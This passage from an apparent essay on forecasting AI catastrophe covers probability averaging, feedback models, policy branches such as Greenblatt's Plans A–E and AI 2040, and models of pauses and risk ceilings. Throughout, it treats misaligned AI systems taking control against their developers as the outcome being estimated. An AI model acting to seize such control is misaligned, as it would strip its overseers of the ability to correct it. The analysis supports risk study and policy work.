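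All of this depends on taking the ordinary average. Of 200 worlds that start from the 10% baseline, 100 with racing and 100 with restraint, about 31 of the first group and 3 of the second would end in catastrophe, which is 34 out of 200, or 17%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives exactly 10%, and the geometric mean of the two probabilities (the square root of their product) is 9.1%, so both methods understate how often catastrophe happens.

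*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, shows how large the gap can be. It draws on a survey in which 42 people estimated the probability of each step in a chain modelled on Carlsmith's, assuming advanced AI gets built. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The author also picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was about 1.6%, which the essay presents as its headline figure.

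The essay is right that the risk may be uneven. About half of its simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while around 5% had a risk of at least 50%. But most of the catastrophes happen in the dangerous worlds, and a geometric mean gives those worlds too little weight for a headline probability. The essay concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds. The median is a better-known way to report the risk in a typical world, and forecasters can print it beside the arithmetic mean.

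### Multiplying the hazard

If a response multiplies the cumulative hazard by m, the risk becomes

P = 1 − (1 − P₀)^m

Doubling the hazard is like living through the same dangerous period twice. A 10% risk leaves a 90% chance of getting through once and an 81% chance of getting through twice, so the risk becomes 19%. Halving the hazard means taking the square root of 0.9, which gives a risk of 5.1%. If doubling and halving are equally likely, the headline probability rises from 10% to 12.1%. From a baseline of 75%, doubling gives 93.8% and halving gives 50%, so the headline probability falls to 71.9%.

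Two effects pull the mean in opposite directions. The average of 2 and one half is 1.25, so doubling and halving raise the average hazard by a quarter. But extra hazard adds less and less probability as catastrophe becomes more likely, because a world can only be lost once. The first effect wins at low baselines and the second at high ones. Using x for the natural logarithm of m, the curvature at x = 0 is

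H e^(−H) (1 − H)

which is positive when H is below 1 and negative above it. An H of 1 corresponds to a probability of 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

That turning point is exact only for very small changes in hazard. It falls to 61.8% when the hazard is doubled or halved, and to about 58% when it is multiplied or divided by 4. The difference rarely matters in practice, but it means that the mean can go down at a baseline of 62%.

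Adding a symmetric amount to the hazard, rather than multiplying it, lowers the mean risk at every baseline. Suppose the hazard is roughly 1% a year for ten years, a 10% risk, and the response adds or removes half a percentage point a year. The risk is then 14.4% or 5.4%, with a mean of 9.9%. The average hazard hasn't changed, so the only remaining effect is that each further increase in hazard adds less risk. The fall is tiny here, but "a symmetric response on the hazard scale" is an incomplete description of a model unless the modeller says whether the response adds or multiplies.

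### Choosing a scale

Once a forecaster has decided that the risk will be either 30.8% or 2.7%, with equal chances, the mean is 16.7% whichever scale they used. The scale matters because people usually specify a response as a factor or a number of points and calculate the outcomes from that. A factor of 4 in either direction turns a 10% baseline into the following figures.

| What the factor of 4 applies to | Lower risk | Higher risk | Mean |
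|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 2.7% | 30.8% | 16.7% |
| Cumulative hazard | 2.6% | 34.4% | 18.5% |
| Probability itself | 2.5% | 40.0% | 21.3% |

The best guide to choosing a scale is how the response would work. Percentage points suit a response that opens or closes one route to catastrophe whose contribution to the risk is known. For example, if a forecaster attributes 2 of their 10 percentage points to theft of a dangerous model, and a state-led project would either prevent the theft or make it twice as likely, the project would lower or raise the forecast by about 2 points. A hazard scale suits a response that changes the yearly risk or the length of the dangerous period, such as a race that brings riskier deployments every year. This scale assumes that risk keeps accumulating for as long as the danger lasts.

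Log-odds are better for a one-off outcome that depends on many considerations, such as whether developers can align the first systems capable of taking over. If technical reasons make success very likely or very unlikely, a moderate change in human effort won't alter the probability much, but it could be decisive when the chances are closer to even. A fixed shift in log-odds reproduces this pattern, though a real policy may not affect the odds equally at every level of danger.

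Statisticians face the same choice when they model yes-or-no outcomes. *Other Choices of Link*, from Rodríguez's Princeton lecture notes, compares log-odds with the complementary log-log scale, the logarithm of the cumulative hazard. The two are close for small probabilities, and it would take extremely large samples to tell which fits better. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such sample, so they can't expect evidence to settle the choice.

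The choice of scale makes little difference when the baseline is low. Doubling and halving a 10% risk gives a mean of 11.7% on the odds scale and 12.1% on the hazard scale. The two scales can shift the mean in opposite directions when the baseline lies between 50% and the hazard scale's turning point. From 60%, doubling and halving the hazard raises the mean to 60.4%, while doubling and halving the odds lowers it to 58.9%. A forecaster in this range should give little weight to a shift in either direction.

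Forecasters can check the assumption by translating it back into ordinary probabilities before averaging. Someone who has written "a factor of 4 either way" can ask whether they believe racing could raise the risk from 10% to 31%. If that seems absurd, the factor is too large, even if it looked reasonable on the log-odds scale.

### Choosing a shape

The two-outcome model is easy to explain, but it implies that the response will certainly have a large effect. Other distributions represent different judgements. All the figures below start from a 10% baseline and apply the response to the odds.

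| Distribution of the response | Chance that it raises the risk | Headline probability |
|---|---|---|
| × 4 or ÷ 4, equal chances | 50% | 16.7% |
| Normal curve, one standard deviation = a factor of 4 | 50% | 16.0% |
| Normal curve, 80% of it between ÷ 4 and × 4 | 50% | 13.9% |
| No effect (50%), × 4 (25%) or ÷ 4 (25%) | 25% | 13.4% |
| × 2 or ÷ 4, equal chances | 50% | 10.4% |
| × 4 or ÷ 2, equal chances | 50% | 18.0% |
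| × 10 (20%) or ÷ 2 (80%) | 20% | 14.7% |

A *two-point distribution* suits a forecaster who expects politics to settle into one of two patterns and thinks anything in between is unlikely. If the forecaster can describe those patterns in detail, it may be better to model them as named branches.

A *normal curve* on log-odds makes small responses more likely than large ones, sets no sharp limit in either direction, and leaves the median at 10%. The two versions in the table differ because "a factor of 4" is ambiguous. If it means one standard deviation, about a third of the curve lies outside the range from ÷ 4 to × 4, and the response has a 6% chance of pushing the risk above 50%. If it means a range that the forecaster is 80% sure of, the curve is narrower and the headline probability is two points lower. Anyone who elicits such a factor from experts needs to ask which they mean.

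A *lump at zero* is a fixed probability that the response makes no difference. This is a serious possibility for many policies, which may be purely symbolic or arrive too late. The lump reduces the shift in proportion to its size, so a 50% chance of no effect halves the rise from 6.7 points to 3.4. The break-even share of racing among the responses that do have an effect stays at 26%, so a reader who thinks a policy will "probably do nothing" still needs a view on what happens if it has an effect.

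In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a model for comparing charitable projects. In some simulated runs an effort to reduce existential risk saves humanity, in many it changes nothing, and in others it backfires and causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. The default settings for AI projects include a nontrivial chance of raising the risk. The model shows that modellers can include harmful outcomes by default, but its numbers don't transfer to a forecast of government responses because it concerns individual projects, which are much smaller than a national policy.

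*Unequal tails* are for forecasters who think the response could move the odds further in one direction than the other. If companies are already moving almost as fast as they can, racing may at most double the odds, while a strong treaty could divide them by 4. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the forecast is 10.4%, almost the baseline, because the larger effect of restraint offsets the curvature. Someone who thinks safety practices are fragile and treaties weak could instead expect racing to multiply the odds by 4 and restraint to halve them, which gives 18%.

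In the last row of the table, the response probably helps, and the median risk is 5.3%. But a one-in-five chance that the response raises the risk to 53% brings the headline probability to 14.7%, and the break-even weight on that outcome is only 10%. Political forecasters who focus on the most likely outcome could easily call this response beneficial, even though it raises the overall risk.

No choice of distribution is neutral. Rethink Priorities warns that when people are truly ignorant, it is hard to know where to put a distribution's boundaries, and that choosing a distribution can give false confidence that the ignorance has been dealt with. In the table, forecasters who all say "it could go either way" can end up anywhere from 10.4% to 18%, depending on the shape they choose. A sceptic could fairly object that the increase in the worked example comes from an invented factor of 4. Forecasters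 should therefore publish the factor and the shape with the result, so that readers can see which judgement produced the increase. Every shape in the table also assumes that the response is unrelated to how dangerous the technology is, which may well be false.

### When perceived risk feeds back into risk

The distributions so far treat the response as a single push. A feedback model makes its size depend on the danger itself, so that greater perceived risk provokes a larger response. Let R be the final risk and f the strength with which perceived risk feeds back into risk. If people judge the risk correctly, then

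R = P₀ + fR, which gives R = P₀ / (1 − f)

If the baseline risk is 10% and f is 0.5, fear of the original 10% leads to racing that adds 5 points. Fear of those 5 points adds another 2.5, and so on until the total reaches 20%, or 2 times the baseline. If f is −0.5, people first remove 5 points, then relax a little because the danger has fallen, and the risk settles at 6.7%, or 0.67 times the baseline.

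If these two values are equally likely, the headline probability is 13.3%. When f is either a or −a, the break-even weight on the positive value is (1 − a)/2, which is 25% here. Unlike on the odds and hazard scales, the mean rises at every baseline for which the formula gives a valid probability, because 1/(1 − f) curves upwards for all f below 1.

The formula is best known from climate science. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) used it to explain why estimates of global warming have a long upper tail. Without feedbacks, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warming also changes clouds, water vapour and the reflectivity of the surface, and most of these changes cause more warming. Roe and Baker therefore divided the 1.2°C by (1 − f), where f is the combined strength of the feedbacks. In their illustration,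 f has a symmetric distribution with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, and the resulting distribution of warming is heavily skewed toward high temperatures.

This explanation carries over to AI only in part. Climate scientists know that f is positive and fairly large, but nobody knows its sign for policy responses. If f is equally likely to be 0.13 above or below 0.65, the mean multiplier is 16% higher than the multiplier at 0.65. The same uncertainty around zero raises the mean by less than 2%. A forecaster can cite the long tail in climate estimates as a reason to expect one in AI risk only if they also think that fear makes the danger substantially worse, or that f is far more uncertain than it is for the climate.

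The formula fails when the feedback is strong. Roe and Baker describe values of f at or above 1 as "unphysical, catastrophic runaway feedback". For probabilities, the formula fails at lower values of f, because the result exceeds 100% when f is greater than 1 − P₀. That limit is 0.9 for a 10% baseline but only 0.4 for a 60% baseline. With the 60% baseline, an f of 0.5 would give 120%. Applying the multiplier to the cumulative hazard avoids this problem. An f of 0.5 then doubles the hazard, which raises the probability from 60% to 84%.

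A normal curve for f can also produce impossible probabilities. If it is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, f has a 3.6% chance of exceeding 0.9, where the formula returns more than 100% or, above 1, a negative number. Cutting the curve off at 1 doesn't help. *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable* (Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau, 2009) shows that the resulting temperature distribution has no finite mean. An AI forecast would then have no headline probability to publish, because that probability is the mean. Capping the risk at 100% makes the mean finite, but its value then depends partly on the cap. It is safer to choose a distribution for f that stops well short of 1.

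A more basic objection is that f may not stay constant. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, argue that the formula is a straight-line approximation, and that the range in which it works shrinks to nothing as f approaches 1. When they keep the next term, the warming is finite at f = 1. The same happens in an invented example for AI. Suppose that f starts at 1, where the simple formula has no answer, but falls by 0.04 for every ten percentage points of risk, perhaps because countries already racing as fast as they can are unable to speed up much. The equation becomes R = 0.1 + R − 0.4R², and its solution is a risk of 50%, which is severe but not infinite.

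Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, reply that realistic changes in the feedbacks don't remove the long tail. They divide the distance from the median to the 95th percentile by the distance from the median to the 5th. The ratio is 4.0 in the original model and at least 2.8 with the changes in feedback they found in published climate studies. For feedbacks centred on zero, the formula gives a ratio of only about 1.5 (their table has 1.2). Their defence therefore depends on measurements of a strongly positive feedback. Nobody has measured f for AI policy, and its sign might change as the danger grows, if governments race when they are mildly worried and stop when they are terrified.

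Climate scientists also disagree about how much knowing f more precisely would help. Roe and Baker concluded that narrowing its range would do little to narrow the range of possible warming. Hannart and colleagues attribute that conclusion to the measure used, the chance that warming falls between 4.5 and 8°C, and show that ordinary measures of spread shrink at least roughly in proportion to the spread in f. If research narrowed f from ±0.5 to ±0.25 around zero, a 10% baseline would become 13.3% or 8.0% instead of 20% or 6.7%. The gap between the two outcomes would fall from 13.3 to 5.3 percentage points, and the headline probability would fall from 13.3% to 10.7%, even if the research didn't show whether f is positive or negative.

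## Splitting the forecast into race and restraint branches

A distribution describes how far a response might move the risk, but not what anyone does. A forecaster who can name the main possibilities may do better to list them and judge each one separately. Each possibility is a *branch*, with its own probability (the *branch weight*) and risk of catastrophe. The headline probability is the sum of each branch's weight times its risk, as in the invented table of restraint, no response and racing that gave 9%. The forecaster counts some futures twice if branches overlap and omits some if the list has gaps.

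### Plans from full effort to neglect

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts futures by the political will to stop AI systems from taking control against their makers' wishes. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and under Plan C, a leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company gets limited computing power to reduce the risk, and under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E.

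The total is a weighted average of the plans' risks, so it must lie between 7% and 75% whatever the weights. Moving 10 points of weight from one branch to another changes the total by a tenth of the difference between their risks. The largest change any such move can make is 6.8 points, which is how much the total falls when the weight moves from E to A.

Greenblatt concludes that most work should go into improving Plans C and D, although Plan A is far safer. This recommendation depends on how likely each plan is as well as how risky it is, since a very safe plan does little to reduce the overall risk if it is unlikely to happen.

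### A worked total from AI 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, has a larger set of plans and uses the same letters for different plans. Its Plan A is a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. The group describes this as "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the plan's prominence in the scenario doesn't indicate how much probability a forecast should give it.

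The weights and risks come from a supplement by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six authors. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario, collects them. Five of the authors gave odds for each plan, and Lifland estimated the chance that each plan avoids a takeover by misaligned AI. The risks below are 100% minus his estimates. The example weights are close to the middle of the authors' ranges.

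| Plan | Authors' weights | Example weight | Takeover risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown deal with China | 3–15% | 9% | 28% | 2.5% |
| B: sabotage China's programme, spend the lead on safety | 8–15% | 12% | 50% | 6.0% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 16% | 55% | 8.8% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 15% | 60% | 9.0% |
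| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 38% | 75% | 28.5% |
| Anything else | | 10% | 61% (assumed) | 6.1% |
| Headline probability | | 100% | | 61% |

The last branch has no published risk estimate, so the table uses the average of the other five. The total would be 55% if that branch carried no risk of takeover and 65% if it were certain to end in takeover.

Moving 10 points of weight from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total by 4.7 points. Moving them from D to C lowers it by 1.5 points, and from C to C+ by only 0.5. The total stays fairly stable even across the paper's full ranges of weights. With no weight on the last branch, it is 56% under the most favourable weights in those ranges and 65% under the least favourable.

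The risk within a branch matters more here than the branch's probability. Under somewhat looser assumptions, the authors' estimates of the takeover risk in Plan D range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project). Because Plan D has a weight of 38%, that disagreement alone moves the total by 17 points. The best way to improve this forecast is therefore probably to study what happens in a race before refining the odds of one.

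The 61% illustrates the method and is not the group's forecast. It combines five people's weights with risk estimates from Lifland alone, who says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures. His estimates are also medians across different ways of carrying out each plan, but the sum should use means. If a plan usually goes moderately well but occasionally goes terribly, the median risk is too low.

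Small changes in wording can alter both columns. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports a 5–20% chance for Plan A "or something like it", which is a slightly broader branch than the one Hamamoto puts at 3–15%. In the same interview, Kokotajlo puts the chance of "total catastrophe" under Plan A at roughly 15%. That is about half of Lifland's 28% for takeover, but total catastrophe may well be a narrower event. The weights can also go out of date quickly. When Kokotajlo discussed the plan with Lawfare, he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

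### Removing overlaps and gaps

Policies change over time, so a single future can fit more than one branch. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that the United States begin with domestic regulation and then try to expand it into an international agreement. A future that followed this path would start as Plan C+ and end as Plan A. To avoid counting it in both, a forecaster can classify each future by the policy in force at a fixed milestone, such as when AI can first do all of a company's programming. The forecaster then has to estimate risk from that milestone onward and count any earlier catastrophe in a separate branch.

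An "anything else" branch covers responses that the named plans leave out, but it needs more than a token probability. One reader commented under AI Futures Project's announcement that the scenario omits the possibility of the US government simply taking over the AI companies. Plan B does merge the main American laboratories into one project under the president, but it also includes sabotage abroad. A takeover without sabotage would fit none of the named plans. If it seems likely, it should have its own branch, because readers can't check the risk assigned to it inside a miscellaneous category.

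### Looking for a branch worse than no response

A list of plans can cover every level of safety effort and still leave out responses that increase the risk. Greenblatt's plans range from almost no effort to a great deal, and the risk is highest, at 75%, under Plan E, which has the least effort. None of them represents a government that takes the danger seriously but makes things worse, for instance by launching a secret crash programme and attacking its rival's data centres. The list is adequate only if the 75% already includes this possibility.

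With risks this high, the omission has a limited effect on the headline probability. Plan E's risk is only 25 points below certainty, so moving 10 points of weight from Plan E to a worse plan can add at most 2.5 points. The omission matters more to someone whose no-response baseline is 10%. Moving 10 points of weight from that baseline to a branch with a 40% risk raises the forecast by almost a third, from 10% to 13%.

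In the *AI 2040* table, too, no plan is riskier than the race, but the scenario's text describes something worse. According to Hamamoto, it warns that politicians could easily distort Plan B into sabotage without the slowdown. This would have all the disadvantages of Plan D, plus more concentrated power and an earlier escalation towards war.

The 50% for Plan B could be an average that includes such a case. Suppose governments carry out Plan B properly three times in four, with a 40% risk, and distort it one time in four, with an 80% risk. The average is 50%, but the distorted version is more dangerous than the race, and a reader who sees only the average would not know that the forecast includes it. If evidence later suggested that the two versions were equally likely, the risk under Plan B would rise to 60% and the headline probability would rise by 1.2 percentage points.

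Plan D's 75% may be a forecast under racing rather than a no-response baseline. Hamamoto calls Plan D the default, in which the United States doesn't really respond at all, but in the story the government's policy towards China is to reach superintelligence first. That policy counts as racing if it comes from fear of what AI would do in China's hands.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two thirds of Plan D's weight is ordinary commercial competition, with a 70% risk, and one third is fear-driven acceleration, with an 85% risk. The average is still 75% and the headline probability is still 61%, but the no-response baseline falls from 75% to 70%. Human responses together therefore lower the risk by 9 points rather than the 14 they seemed to, and one of them, fear-driven acceleration, raises it. A branch that mixes inaction with racing can give the right total but hide which responses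 are harmful.

### Endings and comparisons that lack weights

*AI 2027* splits at the committee's vote into a race ending and a slowdown ending. Treating these endings as branches would give them risks of nearly 100% and zero, so the headline probability would roughly equal the probability assigned to the race. Its authors thought the race was more likely, which is consistent with a headline probability anywhere from just over 50% to nearly 100%.

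An ending combines a decision with one possible result, whereas a branch includes all the results that could follow the decision, such as a race that turns out well or a slowdown that fails. Lifland agreed with the AXRP interviewer that humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the slowdown ending. The company gains only a few months, so the people in the story can't be sure that their AI is safe, although it turns out to be.

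Estimates made for *AI 2040* indicate how much luck this takes. In that scenario, Plan C leads into the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and Plan D into the race ending. According to Hamamoto, Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover on the Plan C path at about 20%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, and Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo at about 70%. So two of the six expect a slowdown of this kind to end in takeover more often than not, even though the published story ends well. A forecast based on the two endings should use risks like these for the slowdown branch and the 45% to 90% for Plan D for the race branch, rather than the 0% and 100% that the plot suggests.

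The August proposal on pacing contains another pair of figures that readers could easily mistake for a forecast. Its most ambitious option is a legal limit on risk. Independent assessors with access to each company would judge its *safety case*, a structured argument that its work is safe enough, and estimate the danger in the coming period. AI Futures Project compares a 75% chance of irreversible takeover at full speed with a chance of around 40% under the limit, while staying ahead of China. The group offers both numbers only "for the sake of example" and stresses its uncertainty.

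The forecast gives a 75% risk at full speed and a 40% risk under the regime, but no probability for either branch. If w is the chance that the United States adopts the regime, and full speed is the only alternative, the overall risk is (75 − 35w)%. That is 68% if w is 20%, and 57.5% if w is 50%. Using 40% as the risk with regulation also assumes that the regime works. The proposal warns that companies would put pressure on the assessors, that a malicious government could abuse its discretion, and that a poor version could crowd out rules that are harder to game. The forecast therefore needs a third branch, in which the regime exists but fails. The risk in that branch could be above 75% if false reassurance led companies to take chances they would otherwise have avoided.

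AI Futures Project translates the 40% into a limit of roughly 1% a month per company, assuming three leading companies. This fits a dangerous period of 18 months, its length at full speed in the example, over which the three companies would produce a total risk of 42%. But the regime is partly meant to slow development, and if it stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of just under 0.6% a month. A branch that changes the speed of development therefore needs a figure for total risk over the whole period, since the monthly risk can fall while the total rises.

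### Restraint that turns back into a race

Restraint can also end before the danger does. A forecaster who assigns a low risk to the treaty branch may be imagining a treaty that lasts, but the branch's weight covers every treaty that governments sign, including those that fail.

This possibility is one of the main reasons *AI 2040* recommends a managed slowdown (Plan A) over an indefinite halt (Plan S). *AI 2040* describes Plan S sympathetically and says it might even be better than Plan A. But according to Hamamoto, it also says that Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race". Safety researchers have less to study while companies can't build more capable systems, so they may have made less progress by the time the race resumes.

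A second race, begun after a pause collapsed, could be faster than the first because developers would have more chips. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the world keeps accumulating computing power during a pause, and that developers who broke out of an agreement might have ten or even a hundred times as much as they would have had without it. *AI 2040* therefore proposes that each side build its new data centres where the other could destroy them or switch them off if the deal collapsed. For example, American data centres might be built in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

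A tree with three stages can represent this: how people *respond*, whether restraint will *hold*, and how development will *resume* if it doesn't. The numbers below are invented. They are based on the earlier table, which gave restraint a weight of 50% and a risk of 4%, but here the 4% applies only to restraint that holds.

| Respond | Hold | Resume | Probability of the path | Risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
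| Restraint (50%) | Yes (60%) | | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Restraint (50%) | No (40%) | Cautiously (50%) | 10% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Restraint (50%) | No (40%) | As a race (50%) | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| No response (30%) | | | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Racing (20%) | | | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Headline probability | | | 100% | | 12.0% |

The probability of each path is the product of the percentages along it. Restraint followed by a new race, for instance, has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

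The three restraint paths contribute 5 percentage points of risk from a total weight of 50%, so restraint now has an average risk of 10%, the same as the no-response baseline. In the original table, restraint had appeared to reliably cut the risk by more than half. The overall probability rises from 9% to 12%, although the only changes are to what happens after people choose restraint.

People who accept every weight in the table can still disagree about whether human responses make the world slightly safer or noticeably more dangerous, because the result depends on how a temporary pause affects later risk. If destroying the new data centres lowered the risk in a resumed race from 30% to 20%, the same as in an ordinary race, the headline probability would be 11%. If the pause had produced enough safety research to bring the risk down to 8% however development resumed, the headline probability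 would be 9.8%, just below the baseline.

The second stage depends on how long restraint has to last. With a 5% chance of breakdown each year, an agreement has a 40% chance of failing within ten years and a 64% chance within twenty. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* regards collapse as the biggest danger of going too slowly, and notes that such deals vary widely in how long they last. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades before they were suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *Introducing Plan A* concludes that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

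A forecast's end date can also hide a collapse of restraint. If a forecast runs to 2035 and a treaty fails in 2037, the treaty counts as a success even if catastrophe follows in 2038. The forecast is correct for the period it covers, but readers may conclude that restraint prevented a catastrophe it only delayed. Forecasters should therefore also report the risk through a later date.

Adding a collapse stage to a risk estimate that already includes one counts the collapse twice. Lifland's 28% risk for Plan A is conditional on somebody attempting the plan and covers different ways of carrying it out, so it may well include attempts that collapse. Modelling collapse separately requires an estimate of the risk if the deal holds, which is presumably below 28%.

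### Stories that attract too much weight

People may give a detailed branch more weight because it is easier to imagine, but each added detail can only make it less likely. If a scenario makes five claims, each with an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are, the whole scenario has a 33% chance of being true. The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of judging a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts.

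Lifland described this trade-off to AXRP. *AI 2027* was meant to follow the most likely option on the main questions, such as whether AI becomes misaligned and how far the government gets involved, but it also needed many invented specifics that the team considered unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. Because the race branch includes every future where the committee votes to continue, rejecting those goals doesn't refute it, and a reader who finds the plot convincing shouldn't give that plot the branch's full probability.

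Choosing the likeliest event at every step creates the opposite problem. Lifland's example is an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely option will never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once within two years. The resulting story is too calm, and Lifland suspected that *AI 2027* should have included more surprises. A forecaster who built branches only from such stories would miss the disruptions that can push governments from restraint into racing, or the reverse.

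One safeguard is to set the weights while the branches are still short, neutral descriptions, before writing the stories. Another is to run the same situation many times. AI Futures Project has run more than 30 rounds of a role-playing exercise that starts in April 2027 of its scenario, the last point that the group considers anywhere close to a robust prediction. At that point, an American company has just built a superhuman AI programmer, and China has stolen a copy. Some rounds ended with an AI that followed human intentions and others with a misaligned one. Sometimes governments let the leading company take control, sometimes somebody invaded Taiwan, and a few rounds escalated into a world war.

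## Why the same policy can lower or raise the risk

The branch risks so far came from people's judgements, so those people had already decided whether each policy response raised or lowered the risk. A model of how danger builds up during development can derive the direction instead. The modeller specifies how capability, safety knowledge and a rival's progress change over time, applies a policy, and sees whether the total risk goes up or down.

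The economist Li Gan (2026) models several ways of slowing AI development in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A legal ceiling on monthly risk cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the country that adopts it develops AI alone. If a rival is racing close behind, the same ceiling raises the global probability from 80% to 97%.

Gan states that the inputs are illustrative and are not estimates of any country's capabilities or the real risk. Several, including the 75%, come from the AI Futures Project's worked example on pacing. A forecaster can therefore learn more from the reasons for the reversal than from the percentages.

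### The parts of the model

Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a developer uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. Progress accelerates because better models help with research and computing power doubles every six months. Going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, but the second half of the scale takes only about three of those months.

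At any moment the hazard, or risk rate per month, is

λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

The *state hazard* h is the monthly danger of having a system of a given capability in use. The *step hazard* k is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, so it depends on how much capability the developer gains. Both grow with capability. The stock of safety knowledge, S, lowers both, and a year of safety research at the normal rate multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36.

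Adding up λ over the full-speed period gives a cumulative hazard of 1.39, or a 75% probability of catastrophe. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months.

### When a month of delay adds risk

Delay has two opposing effects even without a rival. The developer reaches each later stage with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to the systems it already has. A companion paper, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. At full speed, that month removes about 0.108 of hazard through extra knowledge and adds about 0.026 through extra exposure, so its value is roughly 0.083.

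If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only add exposure, and a month of delay would have negative value at every speed of development in Gan's calibration. The same is true if developers do learn but systems are equally dangerous at every level of capability and training adds no danger of its own. Knowledge then grows with calendar time however fast anyone develops, and a slower developer gains nothing by arriving later.

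The effect of a stop also depends on when it happens. The table below applies Gan's formulas to a one-month stop at three different points. In each case, safety research continues at its normal level and, for simplicity, computing power doesn't grow during the stop.

| When development stops for a month | Hazard still ahead | Removed by learning | Added by exposure | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
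| At the start | 1.39 | 0.114 | 0.002 | 72% |
| Month 15, halfway up the capability scale | 1.04 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 74% |
| Month 17, four fifths of the way up | 0.55 | 0.046 | 0.223 | 79% |

Without any stop the total risk is 75%, so the first two stops lower it and the third raises it. Stops begin to raise the risk at about month 16, when the systems in use have become very dangerous and little future hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. Moving the idle research computers to safety work more than doubles the rate of learning, but the late stop still raises the total risk to 78%.

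A forecaster who asks experts whether "a pause" would help is therefore asking about several policies at once. Two experts could agree on every feature of this model and still give opposite answers because one imagines an early pause and the other an emergency stop near the end.

### Adding a follower

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a second country starts six months behind the first. Its speed has two sources:

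follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The second term is *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes. If the leader stops, a follower whose own research adds a constant a per month closes a gap of G in

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. In the full model, where research also accelerates, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that was only six months ahead. The follower never slows down voluntarily, and it builds up safety knowledge at half of the leader's normal rate.

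Gan then applies several policies to the leader alone. The table's two middle columns split the global risk by whose system causes the catastrophe, with small differences due to rounding.

| Leader's policy | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | From the leader | From the follower | Global risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
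| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Research must use older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 12-month pause, computers serve customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| 0.85% of computing power on research, 25% on safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Safety share raised to 25%, research unchanged | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 5% of computing power on research, 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
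| 12-month pause, research computers move to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

The ceiling reduces the risk from the leader's own systems, whose contribution falls from 67% to 49%. But it hardly affects development while the monthly hazard is low, and then slows the leader late in the period, when capability is high. The follower, which has no ceiling, then nearly catches up, with much less safety knowledge. The world now has two very dangerous developers instead of one, and the follower's contribution rises from 13% to 47%. The leader stays ahead throughout, so a government that watched only which developer was ahead would think the policy was working.

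Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a ceiling as fixing the hazard and letting the length of the delay vary. A regulator who promises both a ceiling and a deadline must assume a minimum monthly rate of progress in safety research. If progress is slower than that, development must slow further to stay under the ceiling, and if a follower is racing to catch up, the extra delay would come at the worst time.

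The pause with safety research lowers the risk because it comes at the start, when the systems are weakest, and the knowledge it produces lowers the hazard in every later month. It also uses up the whole lead, with the follower catching up just as the pause ends. If the leader instead uses the spare computers to serve customers during a pause of the same length, the risk is 71% rather than 29%. If the dangerous period takes 36 months at full speed rather than 18, the best pause begins in month 15 and leaves a risk of 49%.

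### If the first arrival does not end the danger

The figures of 80%, 97% and 29% are all calculated as if the danger ends once one country completes its development, for example because it uses its AI to stop the other from finishing. Gan describes this as an assumption, not a result. The last column of the table is calculated without it, so the follower keeps generating hazard until it finishes too.

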